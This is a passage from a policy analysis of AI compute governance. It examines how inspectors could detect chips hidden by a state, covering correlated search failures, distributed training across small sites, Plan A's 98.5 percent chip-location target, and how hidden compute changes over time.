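A custodian that tolerates a 5 percent risk could rule out a single cluster of 10,000 or more if the searches were independent. If they fail together, it can't rule out even 100,000, and the only bound left is the 160,000 from the accounts. The result also depends on the starting probability. If inspectors already believed, because of the gap in the accounts, that a hidden cluster of 100,000 was as likely as not, three independent searches would still leave a 5.7 percent chance that it existed.

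The searches are likely to fail together. A cluster inside a large factory can share the factory's cooling towers and power connection, which weakens both the images and the electricity records as evidence. A state that owns the grid and can threaten potential informants may defeat two more methods at once. The true figure probably lies between the two columns, and inspectors would be wise to plan on the worse one unless they can explain why a disguise would fool one method and not another.

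The same problem arises if the state splits its hidden compute among many clusters. Suppose it has hidden 60,000 H100-equivalents in 60 clusters of 1,000, each with a 77 percent chance of escaping detection. If those chances were independent, the chance that all 60 escaped would be less than one in a million. But the same people probably designed all 60 sites, and a disguise that works at one may work at all of them. The chance of finding nothing could then be close to 77 percent, and a search that did find one site might still miss the other 59.

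### Cluster size and concealment

Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar comparison by size, without assigning probabilities. They first ask what outsiders could find if the owner did not try to hide compute, and then what changes if the owner does try.

| Size in H100-equivalents | No concealment | Active concealment |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
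| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | Much harder, because it resembles ordinary commercial buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | Little left to conceal |

The second column is less certain but more useful for a handover, since a party that leaves a cluster out of its declaration will presumably try to hide it.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before the other parts of enforcement. The other parts deal with chips that inspectors already know exist, but the search has to find unknown facilities, which are harder to detect the smaller they are. The other parts also have a fallback. If monitoring fails at a known data center, someone can cut the power, and if tracking new chips fails, governments can halt production at the handful of factories that make them. The search has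 no such fallback, because inspectors can't switch off a site they haven't found.

Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might reveal them. Secret chip factories would become easier to build as dangerous uses need less compute, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain larger and easier to spot than the clusters inspectors would have to find. If hidden sites go undetected, the system will monitor only the compute its members choose to show.

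Detection shouldn't necessarily get most of the research money. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that progress may be harder on detection than on the other tasks. The worked example somewhat supports this caution, because narrowing the stock estimate helped even when the searches didn't.

### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, because secret data centers may be hard to detect, several data centers can increasingly work together as one, and few companies make the chips. Chips are also closer to what an agreement is meant to control, since a data center may be used for something else.

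This argument is strong for chips that leave the factory after tracking begins, but weaker for chips already sold, which make up nearly everything in a handover. Because there are few factories, inspectors can better estimate how many old chips exist, but that doesn't help them find a chip that has changed hands several times. Scher and Thiergart would locate existing chips through the owner's reports and physical inspections, then keep monitoring them. In a handover, the owner's report is itself in doubt, so inspectors still need a way to look for chips it leaves out.

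Baker and colleagues would build several layers of verification, so that a failure in one need not ruin the whole system. They describe six:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They think the layers are largely independent and that each could eventually verify compliance on its own, though the technical ones need much more research.

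For chips sold before tracking began, much of this redundancy disappears. Older chips may lack adequate security features, and inspectors can attach a device or sensor only to a chip they have already found. The personnel and intelligence layers can help find hidden chips, and Baker and colleagues think governments could use them with fairly little preparation. But a state can weaken both layers at once by involving few people and choosing them for loyalty, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer useful interviews and fewer people for a foreign intelligence service to recruit.

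Neither proposal is enough by itself for a one-time handover. Chip accounts should come first, because they limit how much compute could be hidden even if every search fails. Other checks are worth adding when they fail for different reasons, so a bank record and a satellite image are a better pair than two kinds of satellite image.

### Training across many small sites

Developers normally train a large model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections. Newer methods reduce this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their updates over ordinary internet connections. This is somewhat less efficient because the copies diverge between exchanges, but no site needs to be large.

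Training spread across many small sites would be harder to find by searching for large buildings or heavy power use. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated such training and concluded that it could exceed every compute limit that governments or researchers have proposed, even if each site stayed below the size at which owners would have to register it. The hardware for 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, would cost less than $2 million. The hardware for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $3.8 billion, partly because efficiency falls as the number of sites grows.

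The low end of this range is better supported than the high end. The largest published run using this family of methods took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so 10²⁶ would be about 200 times larger. Rahman acknowledges that the simulator extrapolates well beyond the experiments it is based on, and some of its assumptions, such as an ample supply of training data, favor the evader.

Splitting the chips among small sites does not change the upper bound calculated from the accounts. The hypothetical state could still have up to 160,000 undeclared H100-equivalents, whether they are at one site or thousands. Because distributed training wastes compute, the state would also need more chips to train the same model, which would make the missing chips easier to notice in the accounts.

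Rahman rates six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | No |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Yes |
| Registration limit based on memory | Medium | Medium | Yes |
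| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Yes |

No countermeasure gets a high rating against a state. The registry looks best overall, but Rahman notes that many existing chips lack the firmware for location checks and that nobody can add it later. This gap will last as long as those chips remain useful. Old, untracked chips could also supplement newer ones in the same training run, so even a good registry of new chips would miss some capacity.

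The memory limit is a change to the draft treaty, which would otherwise measure a cluster only by its speed. Owners would have to register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), because some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and memory matters a great deal in distributed training. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a summary that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in April 2026, estimates that with this limit an evader would need five times as many sites and nearly twice as much money. Rahman's full paper, from May, also estimates a fivefold increase in sites but puts the extra cost of a run of 10²⁵ operations at roughly 50 percent.

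Hiding chips at more sites takes more purchases and technicians, and it gives inspectors more chances to find a site that leads them to the others. Distributed training can continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time instead of one after another.

MIRI's summary concludes that an evader would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret. That conclusion rests partly on the assumption that governments would locate a very large percentage of existing chips when the agreement began. In a handover, this comes close to assuming the answer, because the inventory is meant to establish what share of the chips has been found. Rahman's paper is more careful and accepts that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

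### Plan A and the missing 1.5 percent

A central question for *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is what percentage of existing AI chips governments could locate. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centers that each side can audit. The aim is to delay superintelligence until about 2040.

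Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, reports that the group expects to be able to track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, he argues, and customer records can reveal where the rest went. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the end of 2025, the other 1.5 percent would be:

20,200,000 × 0.015 = 303,000

About 300,000 H100-equivalents could complete the year-long run in roughly ten days. Plan A's target goes beyond what public research has achieved. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the total, to remain unaccounted for after further tracing, so Plan A would have to find more than two-thirds of those to meet its target.

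The AI Futures Project estimates, with an 80 percent interval, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began a year before the deal. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently. The 98.5 percent figure appears to be rounded from the cautious end of that range.

The range refers to the whole world's compute. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5 percent of China's chips under audit. On Epoch AI's figures, China had nearly 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and 1.5 percent of those would be 27,000. But 1.4 percent of the world's stock is about 283,000, or about 16 percent of China's. A custodian should therefore check which total any quoted percentage refers to.

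The amount of compute that a fixed percentage represents also grows with the stock. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, and 1.5 percent of that would be 3 million. In the branch where a covert project goes ahead, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the stock.

According to Alexander, the group calculates that a hidden project using the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an AI capable of rapidly improving itself. He treats this as a deadline for the two countries to get what they want from the agreement, before a hidden project could catch up or better chips and algorithms let almost anyone train a dangerous model.

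Critics have disputed that estimate in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement. One argues that controlling large data centers would accomplish little if researchers discovered and published an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic would restrict publication as well. Another participant objects that if only the two governments knew about such an algorithm, each could secretly use it without the other finding out. Defenders reply that the plan is meant to slow algorithmic progress too, and one claims that about 90 percent of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a hidden project would struggle to make breakthroughs itself but could still copy published ones.

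In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to the fear that tracking chips would require a surveillance state. He says Plan A mainly covers specialized chips costing tens of thousands of dollars, so phones and laptops would be unaffected. He adds that hundreds of small chips are a poor substitute for an H100 because of delays and limited memory. This reasonably answers the privacy objection, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication could eventually run on consumer graphics cards. Exempting ordinary owners may then leave out hardware that matters.

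### How the remainder changes

Once every new chip goes to a known site, the number of hidden chips can only fall. What they can do may rise anyway:

effective compute after *t* years = hidden compute × (1 − yearly failure rate)^t × (yearly gain from algorithms)^t

Suppose the invented state has hidden 10,000 H100s and can't replace any that fail. About 6,200 would still work after five years if 9 percent failed each year, which is the high figure implied by Meta's experience with Llama 3. Rahman cites an estimate that better algorithms currently make training three times as efficient each year, and assumes the gain would be 1.5 times a year under a strict treaty.

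| After five years | Working chips | Equivalent number of H100s using today's algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| No better algorithms | 6,200 | 6,200 |
| 1.5 times as efficient each year | 6,200 | 47,000 |
| 3 times as efficient each year | 6,200 | 1.5 million |

A third of the chips would have to fail every year to cancel even the slower rate of improvement. The last row is probably too high for a secret project, which would have to obtain the new algorithms and make them work on old hardware. But even in the middle row, a remainder the custodian considered harmless at the handover could become dangerous within a few years.

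How much the hidden compute matters depends on what the custodian fears. If it fears a rival overtaking it, the hidden compute becomes less of a threat as long as declared compute keeps growing, because both sides can use better algorithms but only the declared side gets new chips. The AI Futures Project relies on this in its scenario, which lets declared compute expand but holds back algorithmic research because algorithms, unlike monitored chips, can leak to a covert project. A larger declared stock is much less reassuring if the custodian fears that someone will train a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon. An agreement that stopped chip production would also keep the hidden chips' share of the world's compute from shrinking.

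The longer a hidden cluster operates, the more likely inspectors are to find it. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a leak, an accident or a repair exposes it, the chance of exposure is 41 percent after five years and 65 percent after ten. In the invented state, where searches that failed together left an 11 percent chance of a hidden cluster of 10,000, five years without a discovery would lower that chance to about 7 percent.

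Those years matter much less if the chips are in storage. Stored chips would need no power and little maintenance, and few people would have to know about them. The owner could wait until better algorithms made them worth switching on.
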